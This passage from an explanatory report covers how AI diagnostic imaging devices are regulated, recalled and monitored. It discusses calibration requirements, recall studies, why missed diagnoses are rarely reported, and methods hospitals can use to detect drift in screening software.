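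| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early use with real patients | Who the users were, how they were trained, how far they followed the advice, and what errors or harms occurred |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials | The software version, how poor images were handled, how the output affected decisions, and an analysis of errors |

The FDA's draft guidance lists the reporting checklists DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI as resources but does not require manufacturers to follow them. The checklists make a trial's weaknesses easier to see but do not prevent them. A trial that reports every item can still be too small or test the software on unusual patients.

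None of these laws, guidance documents or checklists requires a calibration curve for every diagnostic image classifier. In its draft guidance, the FDA asks makers to explain any calibration applied to the output. For products that give a continuous risk score, it lists calibration plots, ROC curves (the AUC is the area under this curve) and decision curves as possible ways to evaluate performance. It also says that software that predicts a patient's future course may need calibration analysis. The AI Act requires makers to declare accuracy figures but does not specify calibration.

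TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting standard for prediction models, comes closest to requiring evidence of calibration. It lists calibration among the measures that researchers should describe, but it applies to published studies, not products. A maker can therefore sell software that displays "90%" without showing that nine in ten patients with that score have the disease. The FDA asks that labelling explain what the output means, which gives reviewers a reason to request this evidence. Hospitals can also ask for a calibration curve before they buy.

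### How often makers recall AI products

In the US, a product recall can mean correcting a product as well as withdrawing it. For software, the remedy is often an update, and hospitals may be able to keep using the product.

Ren and colleagues found that makers had recalled 43 of the 903 AI devices (4.8 per cent) by August 2024, a median of 458 days after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps*, an overlapping study, counted recalls differently and covered devices up to November 2024. It linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recall events, as some devices had several. About 43 per cent of these events came within a year of authorisation, and diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

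Products without clinical testing seem to be recalled more often, but the evidence is weaker than the raw figures suggest. In the study by Ren and colleagues, makers recalled 7.8 per cent of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 per cent of those with one. After taking other features into account, the researchers estimated that a typical radiology device with no reported problems had a 4.9 per cent chance of being recalled within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7 per cent chance with one. The uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely (1.6 to 16.8 and 1.2 to 12.7 per cent).

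Recall rates varied more by product type. Makers recalled 12.1 per cent of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1 per cent of software-only devices. Hardware faults such as overheating or breakage are easy to notice, so the lower rate for software may partly reflect undetected errors.

Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's adverse-event database and the safety notices published in 18 European countries, and found nothing on 826 of the 903 AI devices. Although the search relied on the names of products and makers and could have missed some reports, a lack of reports is poor evidence that a device is safe, because makers recalled 22 of those 826, about half of all the recalled devices.

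### Why a missed diagnosis rarely reaches a database

US makers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices. Hospitals have similar duties for deaths and serious injuries. But someone must first recognise that the device may have contributed, which is unlikely when the harm is a missed diagnosis.

First, someone has to discover the disease. A cancer missed at screening may cause no symptoms for two years, and the patient may then go to a different hospital. Next, someone must look at the old image and find the software's output, which is possible only if the hospital kept that output. If a radiologist also read the image, the hospital may treat the miss as human error. Finally, a product with a stated sensitivity of 90 per cent is expected to miss one cancer in ten, so a single miss does not show that it is working badly.

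Suppose the software misses eight cancers among 10,000 women, and radiologists find five of them anyway, leaving three undetected. If hospitals review the old image in half of such cases, still have the software's output for half of those, and report half of the cases where they have it, the expected number of reports is 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.4. If the software began to miss twice as many cancers, the expected number would still be less than one. These proportions are invented and probably optimistic, but they show why a database of reports could not reveal the change.

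The databases also do not record how many patients a product has been used on, so ten reports might come from a dangerous product that few hospitals use or from an excellent one that has been used on millions of images. Like the databases, European and British rules on serious incidents miss errors that nobody notices.

### Watching for drift before the diagnoses are known

Because reports are so unreliable, someone has to check the software's routine results for a decline in accuracy, often called drift. The FDA notes that users may not notice a decline if the process is highly automated or if different clinicians handle the follow-up. Yet it generally does not require makers of 510(k) devices to submit a monitoring plan unless the special controls for that type of device include one. It can require a plan through De Novo or as a condition of premarket approval. Makers must still handle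 complaints and correct known faults. In practice, much of the monitoring is left to hospitals.

A hospital can start by tracking scanner models, image settings, patients' ages and the share of images that the software rejects, all of which are available the same day. A sudden change may be harmless, but it is a reason to investigate. Rerunning the software on a fixed set of stored images after each update shows whether the scores have changed. This test cannot reveal a problem with a new scanner, because the stored images came from the old one.

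The share of images the software flags is also available immediately, but it is a much better guide to false alarms than to missed disease. For example, a service might screen 1,000 women a week, eight of whom have cancer, using software with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

| | Cancers flagged | False alarms | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal week | 7 | 50 | 57 |
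| False-alarm rate doubles | 7 | 99 | 106 |
| Sensitivity falls to 60% | 5 | 50 | 54 or 55 |

The weekly total would usually vary between about 42 and 71 by chance alone. The hospital would notice the doubled false-alarm rate in the first week. But the fall in sensitivity would be too small to distinguish from normal weekly variation, and the hospital would need more than a year and a half of totals to detect it reliably.

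Comparing the software's output with confirmed cancers is much faster. If radiologists find six cancers per 1,000 women, the service will have about 24 after four weeks of screening, once the biopsy results arrive. The software should have flagged about 22 of them. If it flagged only 14, the hospital would have strong evidence of a problem within a couple of months. For chest X-rays, where biopsies are rare, the hospital can compare the output with the radiologists' written reports, although these also contain errors.

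This check works only if radiologists read the images the software has not flagged, preferably before seeing its output. Otherwise they may miss the same cancers as the software, which will then appear as accurate as before. A programme that leaves low-scoring images unread loses this early warning and must regularly audit a random sample instead. It also needs to link its records to a cancer registry so that it can eventually count interval cancers against the software version that read the earlier mammogram.
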